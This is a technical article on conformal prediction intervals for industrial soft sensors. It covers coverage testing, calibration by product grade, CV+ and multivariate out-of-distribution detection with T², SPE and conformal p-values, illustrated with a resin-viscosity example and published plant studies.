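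The coverage guarantee is an average over all production and does not apply to each product grade separately. If one grade makes up 80% of production and has 95% coverage, the other grade can have 70% coverage and the average is still 90%. For a customer who buys only the second grade, three in ten intervals would miss the true value.

The batches that the plant accepts are also a selection. Suppose 100 of 1,000 intervals miss, and the plant accepts the 600 batches whose intervals lie inside the specification. If 80 of the misses are among those 600, coverage for accepted batches is about 87%, rather than the overall 90%. This could happen when some batches thicken without any change in the sensor readings, because their predictions would look ordinary and the plant would accept them.

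The guarantee does not cover next year's production, when conditions may have drifted, or batch C, whose raw material is missing from the calibration set.

### Intervals that widen for difficult batches

Because the basic procedure adds and subtracts 18 for every batch, its intervals are too wide in quiet operating modes and too narrow in noisy ones, even when average coverage is right. Dividing each calibration error by an estimate of how difficult the batch was to predict can correct this. The k-th smallest ratio then multiplies the estimated difficulty of the new batch:

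$$\text{interval} = \hat{y} \pm q\,\hat{\sigma}$$

Here ŷ is the prediction, σ̂ is the estimated difficulty and q is the k-th smallest ratio. The ensemble's standard deviation can serve as σ̂, and for batch A it was 7. If the 90th smallest ratio were 2, A would get an interval of ±14, and a batch with a standard deviation of 12 would get ±24. For errors that follow a bell curve, a ratio of 1.645 is enough for 90% coverage, so a value of 2 would also show that the ensemble's standard deviations were too small. Scaling helps when the difficulty estimate distinguishes hard batches from easy ones. With a poor estimate, the average guarantee still holds, but the intervals can be wider than the plain ones.

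Conformalized quantile regression adjusts the range that a quantile method predicts. For each calibration batch, the engineers measure how far the laboratory result lies outside the range, counting the distance to the nearer end as negative if the result lies inside. They then move both ends outwards by the k-th smallest of these distances. If a forest gave batch A a range of 434 to 459 and the k-th smallest distance were 3, the interval would be 431 to 462. A distance of −2 would mean that the forest's ranges were too wide, and the interval would shrink to 436 to 457. This variant suits lopsided errors, but it needs enough training data to estimate the quantiles.

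tidymodels' *Conformal inference for regression models*, a guide to a statistics package, tests the method on simulated data whose noise varies with the input. Intervals of constant width covered 90.1% of the results on average but were clearly too wide in some regions and too narrow in others. Conformalized quantile regression with a forest covered 91.8%, and its widths followed the noise. It did badly outside the training range, though. The forest continued at a constant level while a separate neural network supplied the prediction, and in one example the interval did not even contain the predicted value.

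A simpler option for lopsided errors is to calibrate each side separately. With 99 calibration batches, the engineers would use the 95th smallest signed error to set the upper end of the interval and the 5th smallest to set the lower end. On average, at most 5% of results would lie above the interval and at most 5% below. This is useful when resin that is too thick causes more trouble than resin that is too thin.

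### Separate calibration for each grade

The engineers can guarantee a 90% hit rate for every grade by running the procedure separately on each grade's calibration batches, because the rank argument then holds within each grade. They can also group batches by supplier, by operating mode or by whether the prediction lies close to a specification limit, as long as they define the groups without looking at the calibration results.

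Every group needs enough cases of its own. If the 99 batches were divided equally among three grades, each grade would have 33, and the procedure would take the 31st smallest error. The standard deviation of the long-run coverage would rise from 3 percentage points to about 5. A grade with only eight batches would get an infinitely wide interval at the 90% level. Separate calibration is worthwhile when the model's accuracy clearly differs between grades and each grade has at least a few dozen laboratory results. If the errors are similar across grades, pooling them gives a more stable interval width.

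Grouping the calibration cases by supplier would leave none for batch C, so its interval would be infinitely wide. That reflects the uncertainty more accurately than 424 to 460 does, and in practice the batch would need a laboratory test.

### CV+ when laboratory results are scarce

CV+, a method based on cross-validation, uses all 299 of the resin line's laboratory results for both training and calibration. The engineers divide the batches into ten groups and train ten models, each without one of the groups. They then calculate each batch's error using the model that was not trained on it. To build an interval for a new batch, they take each past batch in turn, predict the new batch's result with the model that left that past batch out, and subtract and add the past batch's error. This gives 299 lower values and 299 upper values. With α = 0.10, the interval runs from the 30th smallest lower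 value to the 270th smallest upper value.

The proven minimum hit rate for CV+ is close to 1 − 2α rather than 1 − α, so an interval labelled 90% is guaranteed to contain the true value only about 80% of the time. The rank argument holds only if one model produces all the errors. CV+ compares the new batch with different past batches using different models, so the comparisons may not form a single consistent ranking. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the minimum for cross-conformal prediction, a related method whose result always lies inside the CV+ interval, so the minimum also applies to CV+. For ten groups and about 300 batches, their formula gives roughly 75%. Leaving out one batch at a time raises the minimum to exactly 80% but requires 299 models.

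They add that the cross-conformal method generally achieves coverage of about 1 − α in practice. That is enough for a plant that only needs good typical performance, but a plant that has promised a customer provable 90% coverage would have to leave out one batch at a time and set α to 0.05, or go back to split conformal prediction.

tidymodels compares the two on simulated data with constant noise and a target of 90%. Split conformal prediction, with 1,000 training cases and another 250 for calibration, covered 93.0% of 10,000 test cases with intervals 0.73 wide. CV+ with ten groups used only the 1,000 training cases and covered 89.4% with a width of 0.65. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, so even a perfect model would need a width of about 0.66. The CV+ intervals were thus close to ideal, while the split intervals were somewhat too wide, which can easily happen by chance with 250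 calibration cases. A single comparison can't show which method is better in general, but it does show that CV+ can do without a separate calibration set. In return the plant has to run ten models for every prediction and keep all ten if it wants to reconstruct a decision later.

### Results from a flotation plant

Uddin and Löfström note that published industrial tests are rare. *Cross-Modal Interaction Fusion-Based Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Method for Industrial Froth Flotation Concentrate Grade* (2025) describes one at a tungsten plant. Flotation separates valuable mineral from waste rock by making it stick to air bubbles. The soft sensor estimates the concentrate's grade from photographs of the froth, while conventional analysis typically takes one to two hours. The researchers collected 1,800 images with laboratory grades between January and June 2022 and used 1,440 for training,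 180 for calibration and 180 for testing.

The researchers compared several ways of setting 90% intervals around the same predictions. Their preferred method finds the calibration images most similar to the new one and sets the interval width using only the errors on those images. It covered 92.2% of the test results, with an average width of 7.9 on the paper's grade scale. A conformal method based on quantile regression gave narrower intervals, averaging 6.3, but covered only 85.1%. They attribute the shortfall to biased quantile estimates. Chance could also explain it, because with 180 calibration and 180 test cases, coverage would vary by about 3 points either way even if the plain procedure worked perfectly.

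The paper calls the preferred intervals statistically guaranteed, but the rank proof does not apply to them. The researchers multiply each width by a factor that starts at 1.2 and rises until the intervals cover 90% of the calibration set, and they use the same set to choose other settings, such as the number of similar images. The 92.2% coverage is therefore a fairly encouraging measurement, not a guarantee. The paper does not state whether the test images were taken after the calibration images. If the researchers shuffled the six months of images before dividing them, the test ore came from the same weeks as the calibration ore, and the result is weak evidence of coverage in July.

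## Testing whether the intervals hold

The resin line's 90% intervals come from 99 past batches, so only later batches can show whether they work in production. The engineers need an acceptance test that a customer or auditor could repeat. They should write down what counts as a pass before they see any results, and then:

1. Freeze the model, the interval width and the software version.
2. Predict every later batch in production order, before its laboratory result arrives.
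3. Count how many results fall inside their intervals, and compare the width of the intervals with the specification.
4. Repeat the count for each product grade, each season and each band of predicted viscosity.

Production order matters because mixing old and new batches hides drift. If the engineers pooled the 99 calibration batches with 200 later ones, shuffled them and drew a new calibration set, average coverage would be about 90% even if the plant had changed completely in between. Shuffling is still useful for checking the software. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), if the average coverage over many random splits does not match a simulation, the implementation probably contains an error.

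### 164 hits out of 200

In this invented test, 164 of 200 laboratory results fall inside their intervals, although the engineers expected 180. The observed coverage is 82%.

A plain binomial test treats every batch as an independent draw with a 90% chance of a hit. The number of hits then has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 4.2, so 164 is 3.8 standard deviations below the expected 180. Chance alone would produce such a result less than once in a thousand tests.

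But the binomial test assumes that the true coverage of these intervals is exactly 90%. If the 99 errors used to set the width of ±18 were unusually small, all 200 intervals are too narrow. As the previous section showed, true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, or 6 batches in 200. Combining this with the binomial variation gives a standard deviation of √(4.2² + 6.0²), or 7.3 batches, so the result is only 2.2 standard deviations below the expected count.

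Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derived the exact distribution of the number of hits. For n calibration batches and m test batches, when α(n+1) is a whole number, its standard deviation is:

$$\sqrt{m\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\frac{n+m+1}{n+2}} = \sqrt{18 \times \frac{300}{101}} \approx 7.3$$

Under this distribution, about 3% of tests would produce 164 hits or fewer even if the engineers had done everything correctly and the plant had not changed.

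An auditor needs both tests because one checks the procedure and the other checks the intervals now in use. The figure of 2.2 for the procedure is suspicious, but it does not prove that the engineers made a mistake or that the process drifted. The figure of 3.8 for the intervals shows that ±18 does not cover 90% of current production, even if the cause was an unlucky calibration set.

A formula in Marques F.'s proof makes this concrete. If all the batches are exchangeable and 164 of 200 were hits, the chance of a hit on the next batch is:

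$$\frac{90+164}{99+200+1} = 84.7\%$$

Even under the most favourable explanation, therefore, the resin maker should not label its intervals 90%. The auditor should reject the label, ask for a recalibration that includes the new results, and check when the 36 misses occurred. If they are spread evenly over the period, an unlucky calibration set is a plausible cause. If most are recent, the process has probably drifted, and recalibrating on the older batches would not help much.

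Banking supervisors already use a verdict between pass and fail. Rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) sort banks' risk models into green, amber and red zones by the number of exceptions, meaning outcomes the model failed to capture, in a sample of 250. Up to four exceptions are green. Amber means that there is reason to doubt the model but the result is inconclusive, and red means that the model almost certainly has a problem. BIS calculates that even an accurate model with 99% coverage would produce exactly five exceptions, which is in the amber zone, in 6.7% of samples. The resin line's result would also be amber as a test of whether the procedure is sound.

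Reducing the 3 points of variation that come from the calibration set takes more calibration batches, not more test batches. Marques F. calculates that 90 calibration batches are enough for long-run coverage to fall within 5 points of 90% nine times in ten, but that falling within 1 point equally often takes 2,429.

### Width and a score that includes it

Very wide intervals can pass any coverage test, so the engineers should also compare the width with the tolerance, which for the resin is the 80 mPa·s between the specification limits. Their intervals are 36 mPa·s wide, or 45% of the tolerance. An interval fits inside the specification only if the prediction is between 418 and 462 mPa·s, the middle 55% of the range. If the intervals were 80 mPa·s wide, only a prediction of exactly 440 mPa·s would fit.

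Coverage and average width can both look good even when the intervals are useless. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two doctors who predict recovery times. Alice tells every patient 0 to 4 years, which is right for 60% of them. Bob picks three quarters of his patients at random and tells them 0 to 5 years, which is right for 80% of that group. He tells the rest that they will recover immediately. Bob's coverage is also 60%, and his intervals average 3.75 years, which is narrower than Alice's 4.

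Engineers can use a milder version of Bob's method by accident. Some methods train a separate model to estimate how difficult each batch is, and the result depends partly on chance. If engineers train this model several times and report the run with the narrowest intervals, the improvement may be no more real than Bob's. Min and colleagues suggest repeating the whole calculation and measuring how much the interval for the same input changes.

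A proper score is a more general protection. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain that a score is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. For an interval from l to u, one such score is:

$$\text{interval score} = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance of the result outside the interval})$$

A lower score is better. At the 90% level, each mPa·s outside the interval adds 20 points. A resin batch scores 36 if its result lies inside its interval and 136 if the result is 5 mPa·s above the upper end. An interval of zero width, like those Bob gives a quarter of his patients, would score 160 if it missed by 8. If the 36 results outside their intervals missed by 5 mPa·s on average, the mean score over the 200 batches would be 54.

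The engineers can use this number to compare methods on the same batches, but it has no natural pass mark, so they still need the coverage count. For models that return a full probability distribution, they can use the continuous ranked probability score in a similar way.

### The calibration plot

Intervals can be right at the 90% level and wrong at others. To make a calibration plot, the engineers calculate intervals at stated levels of 10%, 20% and so on, count the hits at each level, and plot observed coverage against stated coverage. Correct intervals give points close to the diagonal. Points below it mean that the intervals are too narrow, as in the resin test, where observed coverage was 82% for a stated 90%. If the curve followed the diagonal up to 70% and then dropped below it, ordinary errors would be as expected but large errors would be too common. Ma and colleagues compared samplers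 using the expected calibration error, which summarizes this plot as one number.

All the points come from the same batches, so a curve that lies below the diagonal at nine levels isn't nine separate failures.

A second plot checks the predictions themselves. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases with similar predictions and averaging the outcomes in each group. Resin batches with predictions between 460 and 470 should have an average laboratory result of about 465. If the average is 472, the soft sensor reads too low in the range where the plant is most at risk of accepting resin that is too thick.

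### Coverage by grade, season and distance from the limit

Average coverage can look good even when coverage is poor for one grade or season, so the engineers have to count hits within each group. Dividing the 200 batches equally among three grades would leave about 67 in each, and chance alone would move a grade's observed coverage by 3.7 points. Splitting each grade into four seasons would leave about 17 batches per group and a variation of 7 points. With twelve groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is almost an even chance that at least one group fails even if coverage is correct in all of them. A test that covers only the summer cannot check winter coverage.

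Some groups also have too few calibration cases. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), which audits predictions for Alzheimer's patients, traces poor coverage in subgroups to two causes. When patients share one interval width, coverage is low in groups with more large errors than average. When each group has its own calibration, a small group may have too few cases for a finite interval. If the software uses the largest available error instead, coverage with n cases is n/(n+1), which is 80% for a grade with four calibration batches. An auditor should ask what the software does when a group has too few cases for a finite interval.

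Automatic searches for badly covered groups cannot safely replace groups chosen in advance. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) compared such searches on artificial data with eight inputs, only one of which affected the noise. They tested two sets of 90% intervals on 1,500 cases. One set had correct coverage everywhere, while the other had coverage that varied with the inputs and was off by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Grouping cases by similar inputs gave an average gap of 1.4 points for the correct intervals and 1.6 for the faulty ones, which was too small a difference to distinguish them. A search for the worst slice of the data reported coverage of only 79% for the correct intervals, because a search over many slices will find one with low coverage by chance.

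Braun and colleagues propose training a classifier to predict from the inputs whether a result will fall inside its interval. If the classifier does better on unseen cases than a constant prediction of 90%, coverage depends on the inputs. This method estimated the average deviation at 9.1 points for the faulty intervals and about zero for the correct ones. The resin line has only 36 misses, though, which may be too few to train a useful classifier.

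To check the intervals at different distances from the limit, the engineers must group batches by predicted viscosity and not by the laboratory result, because grouping by the result makes even perfect forecasts look bad. Lerch and colleagues simulated a forecaster with the best possible information and another who always added 2.5 to the correct forecast. Over all cases, the mean error was 0.64 for the first and 2.51 for the second. Among roughly the largest 5% of outcomes, it was 1.35 for the first and 1.16 for the second, so the deliberately wrong forecasts looked better. Extreme results are often extreme because of unpredictable noise, so selecting them selects the cases in which the noise was large.

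### Five years of semiconductor chemicals at Merck

The most detailed industrial test of this kind comes from Merck, the German chemicals company. Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, used about 1,200 batches of one formulated chemical, produced over five years. A random forest predicted a quality value before production began, using raw-material test results and environmental data, which lets the plant choose which lots of raw material to combine. During this period, a supplier moved production of one raw material to another site, and about 30% of the batches date from after the move. Batches from before and after the move form two almost separate clusters in a plot of the raw-material data. The data also drifted gradually over more than 40 months.

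The team calculated intervals with CV+, whose proven minimum coverage is lower than the stated level. They compared predictions with the control limits because the specification limits for such chemicals are usually much wider.

Point predictions identified in advance only 1.9% of the batches that ended up outside the control limits. When the team instead flagged every batch whose 90% interval crossed a control limit, they caught over 80% of them.

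The paper reports no false-alarm rate, so the 80% detection rate is hard to interpret. Flagging 80% of batches at random would also catch about 80% of the bad ones. In the retraining tests, the intervals settled at about half the width of the control range. An interval that wide crosses a limit whenever the prediction is within a quarter of the range of either limit. If predictions were spread evenly over the range, this rule would flag half of all batches. If most were close to the centre, it would flag far fewer. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 batches are out of control and the rule catches 40. With 60 false alarms, 40 of the 100 warnings would be correct. With 460 false alarms, only 40 of the 500 warnings would be correct, and operators would probably start to ignore them.

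The paper does not state the number of out-of-control batches either. If the 1.9% is a simple proportion, there must have been at least 52, because no smaller number of batches can give a proportion that rounds to 1.9%. That is over 4% of production, compared with the 0.27% expected from a stable process with these limits.

The comparison with point predictions also favors the intervals. A random forest averages past results, so its predictions stay close to the middle and rarely cross a limit. A fairer baseline would flag any point prediction within a fixed margin of a limit. CV+ intervals have nearly the same width for every batch, so a margin of half that width would flag almost the same batches. Most of the improvement from 1.9% to 80% therefore probably comes from having a margin at all. Conformal prediction sets the size of that margin from measured errors.

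The team also sorted the batches by their actual quality value into 20 groups of equal size. Coverage was above 90% in the middle of the range but fell below 90% near the control limits, especially the upper one, where the model's errors were also larger. Gao and colleagues think the most likely reason is an unmeasured factor that affects the extreme batches. They may be right, but because they grouped by actual value, some of the drop would appear even with perfect intervals. Grouping by prediction would show whether predictions close to the limit are less reliable.

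The drop still matters for catching bad batches. If a batch is out of control and its interval contains the true value, the interval must cross the limit and trigger a flag. The share of bad batches caught is therefore at least the share whose intervals contain the true value. Since the rule caught only about 80% of bad batches, the nominal 90% intervals contained the true value for at most about 80% of them.

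The team argues that users have an extra safety margin because the plant chooses raw materials to give a prediction in the centre of the control range, where coverage exceeds 90%. But they found this high coverage for batches that turned out to be central. Some batches predicted to be central ended up near a limit, so coverage across all batches with central predictions could be lower.

### What retraining changed

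Gao and colleagues compared a model that they never retrained with models retrained every 100 batches or every five, which is roughly every half year or every ten days at three to four batches a week. Without retraining, many errors were larger than the whole control range. Retraining every 100 batches helped only marginally. When drift was gradual, retraining on that schedule with only the latest 100 batches sometimes led to more bad predictions than never retraining.

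Retraining every five batches worked best, but the reported benefit differs between two comparisons. In one, out-of-range predictions fell by about 80%. In the main benchmark, errors larger than half the control range fell by only 25 to 30% after the sudden supplier change and by 10 to 15% under gradual drift. Errors between a quarter and half of the control range fell by about 50% after the supplier change. The paper does not define "out-of-range" precisely, so the two comparisons may count different errors.

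More frequent retraining also brought the coverage of the 90% intervals closer to 90%, and the intervals became narrower. Searching for new model settings at each retraining increased training time by 40 to 60%. The search reduced the largest errors somewhat, but the team did not consider it worthwhile for routine updates.

A plant that retrains this often has to freeze the retraining procedure for the acceptance test, rather than a single model, and test the predictions each model made while it was in use. It also needs a steady supply of laboratory results. A plant that tests only one batch in ten would produce 50 batches before it had five new results. It is uncertain how far Merck's schedule suits other processes, because the study covers one quality value of one product and its data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

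### Testing the unit on which the decision rests

The resin test counts individual batches, which is right if the plant releases each batch separately. If a customer receives ten batches in one tanker and rejects the whole load when one is bad, the plant needs to know how often all ten intervals hold. With 90% coverage and independent misses, all ten hold for about 35% of tankers.

Bùi (2026), in *Blockwise Joint Conformal Prediction for Simultaneous Multi-Component Condition Monitoring of Hydraulic Systems*, measured this effect on a laboratory hydraulic rig. The model had to identify the condition of four components: a cooler, a valve, a pump and an accumulator. For each one, it returned a set of possible conditions instead of an interval, with a stated coverage of 95%. The data contained 144 combinations of conditions with ten operating cycles each, and Bùi repeated the test with 30 random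 divisions of the combinations.

All four sets were correct in only about 82% of cycles, close to the 81% that four independent sets would give. They were correct in all ten cycles for about half of the combinations (50% with one type of model and 55% with another). Independent cycles would have given about 13%, so the misses tended to be concentrated in the same combinations. A maintenance team that waits for ten cycles before it acts would have a complete and correct diagnosis only about half the time, although the sets for each component have their stated 95% coverage.

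Bùi addresses this by calibrating on blocks of ten cycles. Each block contributes its largest error over all components and cycles, and the usual rank rule sets the limit from these errors. This raised coverage of whole blocks to 97% for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and 95% for a random forest. But the answers became much less specific. Of the 144 possible states of the whole system, logistic regression left an average of 104 open, up from about 4, and the random forest left about 14, up from 2 or 3.

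Bùi also applied the block method to cycles in which the rig had not yet settled. The calibration data included no such cycles. Block coverage fell from 95% to 83% with the random forest but only from 97% to 94% with the logistic regression, whose sets were so large that they seldom excluded the right answer. These figures come from a single-author preprint and one laboratory rig, so they may not hold in a factory. The arithmetic of combining several sets still applies anywhere.

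The resin maker could calibrate whole tankers in the same way, but its 99 calibration batches contain only nine complete groups of ten. Nine groups is the minimum for a 90% guarantee, and with so few the engineers must use the largest error in any group. If one of the groups includes the batch with the error of 31 mPa·s, every interval will be 62 mPa·s wide, in a specification range of 80 mPa·s. The whole interval will then fall within the limits only if the prediction is between 431 and 449 mPa·s.

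## Detecting operation outside the model's experience

Coverage tests need laboratory results, and there are none yet for batch C, which has a new supplier and a predicted viscosity of 442 mPa·s. The engineers do have the batch's sensor readings, and a deviation flag compares these with the readings in the training data. Chemical engineers developed the basic method in the early 1990s to monitor whole plants.

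Checking each sensor against its own control limits can miss an abnormal combination of readings. Kourti and MacGregor (1995), in *Process analysis, monitoring and diagnosis, using multivariate projection methods*, simulated a polyethylene reactor with fouling, a build-up of deposits that hinders heat transfer. They tracked the conversion rate and four molecular properties of the product. At two of the fouled points, all five values were within their own limits, but the combination did not fit the correlations of normal operation. A chart of the combined values flagged both points.

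### Two distances from the training data

Suppose pressure on the resin line falls as temperature rises, because hot resin is thinner and easier to pump. The engineers express each reading as a number of standard deviations from its mean, and the correlation between temperature and pressure is −0.9.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted combination of readings that varies most across the training batches, then the next one that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With these two sensors, the first component is (temperature − pressure)/√2, with a variance of 1.9, and the second is (temperature + pressure)/√2, with a variance of 0.1. The engineers keep the first component as the usual pattern and treat the second as noise.

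A batch can then be unusual in two ways, as MacGregor and Kourti (1995), in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, explain. It can lie far out along the usual pattern, which Hotelling's T² measures, or it can depart from the pattern, which the squared prediction error (SPE) measures:

$$T^2=\sum_{a=1}^{A}\frac{t_a^2}{s_a^2},\qquad \text{SPE}=\sum_{j=1}^{m}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2$$

A is the number of components kept, t is the batch's value on a component and s² is that component's variance in the training data. There are m readings x, and x̂ is the value that the kept components imply for each reading. Three invented batches show the difference:

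| Temperature | Pressure | T² | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | −1.5 | 2.4 | 0 |
| +4 | −4 | 16.8 | 0 |
| +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

The first batch is a little hot, and its pressure is low, as expected. The second follows the same relation between temperature and pressure but is far outside the usual range. In the third, each reading is normal on its own, but the batch is warm and its pressure is high, which should not occur together.

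When there are many correlated sensors, MacGregor and Kourti advise against putting all the components into T² and dropping the SPE. The last components have tiny variances, so dividing by them makes harmless noise trigger an alarm.

### Limits, and the result for batch C

If the readings follow a multivariate normal distribution, the T² limit for a new batch comes from the F distribution:

$$T^2_{\text{limit}}=\frac{(n-1)(n+1)A}{n(n-A)}\,F_{\alpha}(A,\,n-A)$$

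The full resin line has more than two sensors, and the engineers keep three components from their 200 training batches. The fraction is 3.05 and the 99% point of F is 3.88, so the limit is about 11.8. The limit would be 11.3 if they knew the true variances and correlations, and about 18 if they had only 20 batches.

For the SPE, many plants use an approximation that Jackson and Mudholkar published in 1979. *Robust Multivariate Functional Control Chart* (2022) gives it as:

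$$\text{SPE}_{\text{limit}}=\theta_1\left[\frac{c\sqrt{2\theta_2h_0^2}}{\theta_1}+1+\frac{\theta_2h_0(h_0-1)}{\theta_1^2}\right]^{1/h_0}$$

Here θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the sums of the discarded components' variances, squared variances and cubed variances, h₀ is 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²), and c is 2.326 for a 99% limit. The two-sensor example has one discarded component with a variance of 0.1, which gives a limit of 0.66. The third batch's SPE of 4.5 is almost seven times the limit.

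Engineers can set both limits from data instead of assuming a normal distribution. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) estimates the components on one part of the data and sets the limits from the values observed on another part. The limits need separate data because the components fit their training batches too closely, which makes the SPE of those batches too small.

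Batch C has a T² of 4.1. The average for three components is about 3 and the limit is 11.8, so the batch is well within the usual range. Its SPE is 14.2, above the limit of 6.0. Every individual reading looked normal, but the new material broke a correlation that held in the training data. If warm resin now needs more pressure, it may be thicker than the soft sensor predicts. The two statistics cannot confirm that, but they give the engineers a reason to doubt the predicted 442 before the laboratory result arrives.

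The choice of reference data determines what the flag means. For plant monitoring, engineers build the components from periods of good operation and leave out known faults. A soft sensor's flag should instead use the batches that trained the soft sensor, good or bad. If 20 of those batches were too thick, the model has learned from thick batches, so another thick batch need not raise a flag.

MacGregor and Kourti also tried the charts on 25 batches from an industrial polymerisation reactor, two of which the producer had classed as bad. Quality results became available only several hours after production, but each batch had readings from 10 sensors at 83 points in time. MacGregor and Kourti built a model from the 23 good batches and tested the bad ones against it. One bad batch exceeded the 95% SPE limit at almost every point and crossed the T² limit after 15 points. The other also crossed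 both limits early. Two bad batches are too few for a strong test, and MacGregor and Kourti say that reliable limits usually need more than 50 good batches.

### Autoencoders, neighbours and densities

PCA describes the usual pattern with straight lines and flat planes, but real plants often follow curves, partly because of their feedback controllers. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) compares PCA with methods that allow for curves, using ten copies of a simulated chemical plant with a fault in only one of them. PCA detected none of the simulated faults, while the other methods did detect faults. The set-up was deliberately difficult, so the result does not show that PCA usually fails.

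An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. As with the SPE, the engineers train the network on the training batches, set a limit from the reconstruction errors on other familiar batches, and compare each new batch's error with that limit. They can also calculate a T² on the compressed numbers, and *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) charts both the reconstruction error and T². If a network is flexible enough to reconstruct almost any input, it will also reconstruct abnormal ones and fail to flag them.

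Mascha (2026), in *Operating visual machine learning systems in a manufacturing environment*, built such a monitor for an Osram plant that makes headlight lamps. One network classifies photographs of a weld as acceptable or defective. An autoencoder measures how far each photograph is from the classifier's training images, and a distance beyond the control limits indicates that the classifier is working outside its experience. The plant monitors the model with the same kind of chart it already uses for the product.

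A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the new batch to, say, its fifth-closest training batch, and it needs no model of the pattern. This helps when a plant makes several grades. Suppose one grade runs at −1 on the main component and another at +1, with little spread around either. A batch at 0 has a T² of zero because it lies exactly at the average, but its nearest-neighbour score is high because no training batch is near it. A density score also detects this gap. It places a small bell curve on every training batch, adds up their heights at the new batch's position, and flags the batch if the total is low. The global similarity index, covered later in the discussion of control, is another way to compare an input with past data.

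Both scores become less reliable as sensors are added, because 200 batches are too few to fill a space with dozens of dimensions, and every batch ends up far from every other. A common remedy is to measure distances between the component values only and use the SPE chart to monitor the variation those components leave out.

### Conformal p-values and control charts

T², SPE, reconstruction error and density have different units and different limits. A conformal p-value puts any of them on the same scale by ranking the new batch's score s among the scores of n calibration batches:

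$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores}\ge s}{n+1}$$

None of the resin line's 99 calibration batches has an SPE as high as batch C's 14.2, so the batch's p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. This follows from the same rank argument as conformal intervals, because if C were exchangeable with the calibration batches, its score would have a 1 in 100 chance of being the highest. An SPE of 140 would also have given 0.01, so the plant should record the score along with the p-value.

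*Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (Burger, 2025) builds control charts from this idea. The simplest chart scores each measurement by its distance from the median of past measurements and sets the limit by the conformal rank rule instead of three standard deviations. Matching a traditional chart's false alarm rate of 0.27% takes at least 370 past measurements. Because the median comes from those same measurements, the guarantee is only approximate. A second chart plots a prediction interval for each product, and a sudden widening is an early warning that conditions are noisy or unfamiliar to the model. This works only if the width comes from a model of local variability, since a fixed interval such as the resin line's ±18 never widens. The third chart plots the p-value of a whole set of sensor readings against one line, such as 0.01, so operators do not need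 to understand the underlying detector.

Burger's p-value leaves out the "+1" in both places, so batch C would get 0 instead of 0.01. With 99 calibration batches and an alarm line at 0.01, the two versions flag the same batches. If a plant sets the line at 0.001, Burger's version still flags every batch that scores above all 99, which happens by chance once in a hundred batches instead of the intended once in a thousand. With the "+1", the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, so the chart never raises an alarm, which at least makes the lack of data obvious.

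The charts have so far been tested only on simulated data. Burger reports that the conformal chart was more sensitive than a traditional one to a shift in the mean, for both normal and exponential data, and writes that the charts still need validation in real factories.

The 1% false-alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Event Sequences* notes of conformal detectors generally. If a plant sets its alarm limit at the highest of 99 calibration scores, there is about a one in seven chance that its own long-run false-alarm rate is above 2%. Slow change over many batches weakens the guarantee further, and Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026) propose a p-value that adapts to such change.

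A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of normal batches would have a p-value that low, not that this batch has a 1% chance of being normal. Suppose 10 of 1,000 batches run under unfamiliar conditions, and a detector that flags p-values below 0.01 catches 9 of them. It will also flag about 10 of the other 990 by chance, so about half of the flags are false.

### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

Most comparisons of these detectors use the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation of a chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, and the simulation records 52 variables every three minutes. Each standard test run lasts 48 hours, and one of about 20 faults starts after eight hours. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) defines the detection rate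 as the percentage of faulty samples that the method flags, and the false-alarm rate as the percentage of normal samples that it flags.

Recent comparisons often report something else. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, tested five methods and give an accuracy for each fault, in per cent. Their "ensemble" is a set of linear regressions that each predict one sensor from all the others, and the LSTM is a neural network for sequences. These are five of the 17 faults in their table:

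| Fault | Limits on each sensor | PCA | Autoencoder | Regression ensemble | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: reactor cooling water temperature | 87.1 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 99.7 | 98.5 |
| 5: condenser cooling water temperature | 41.0 | 16.4 | 65.7 | 99.7 | 28.6 |
| 10: temperature of feed C | 49.3 | 19.1 | 19.5 | 66.1 | 20.7 |
| 11: reactor cooling water temperature | 72.3 | 48.1 | 51.9 | 69.8 | 72.3 |
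| 19: unknown | 42.3 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 69.4 | 22.8 |

The regression ensemble did best overall. The abstract gives its range as 80% to 100%, but the ensemble scored between 65% and 70% on five faults. Faults 4 and 11 both affect the temperature of the same cooling water. In fault 4 the temperature shifts to a new level and stays there, whereas in fault 11 it varies at random, so some readings look normal while the fault continues.

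Separate limits on each sensor scored higher than PCA on all 17 faults. This seems to contradict the case for multivariate charts, but the paper publishes no false-alarm rates, and 52 independent charts with three-sigma limits would raise at least one false alarm in about 13% of normal samples. PCA's accuracy of 8.9% on fault 19 is also oddly low. A detector that never raised a flag would score 16.7% in a standard test run, because it would be right for the first eight of 48 hours. Either the runs were not standard or the figures are not ordinary accuracies, so the differences between columns deserve little weight.

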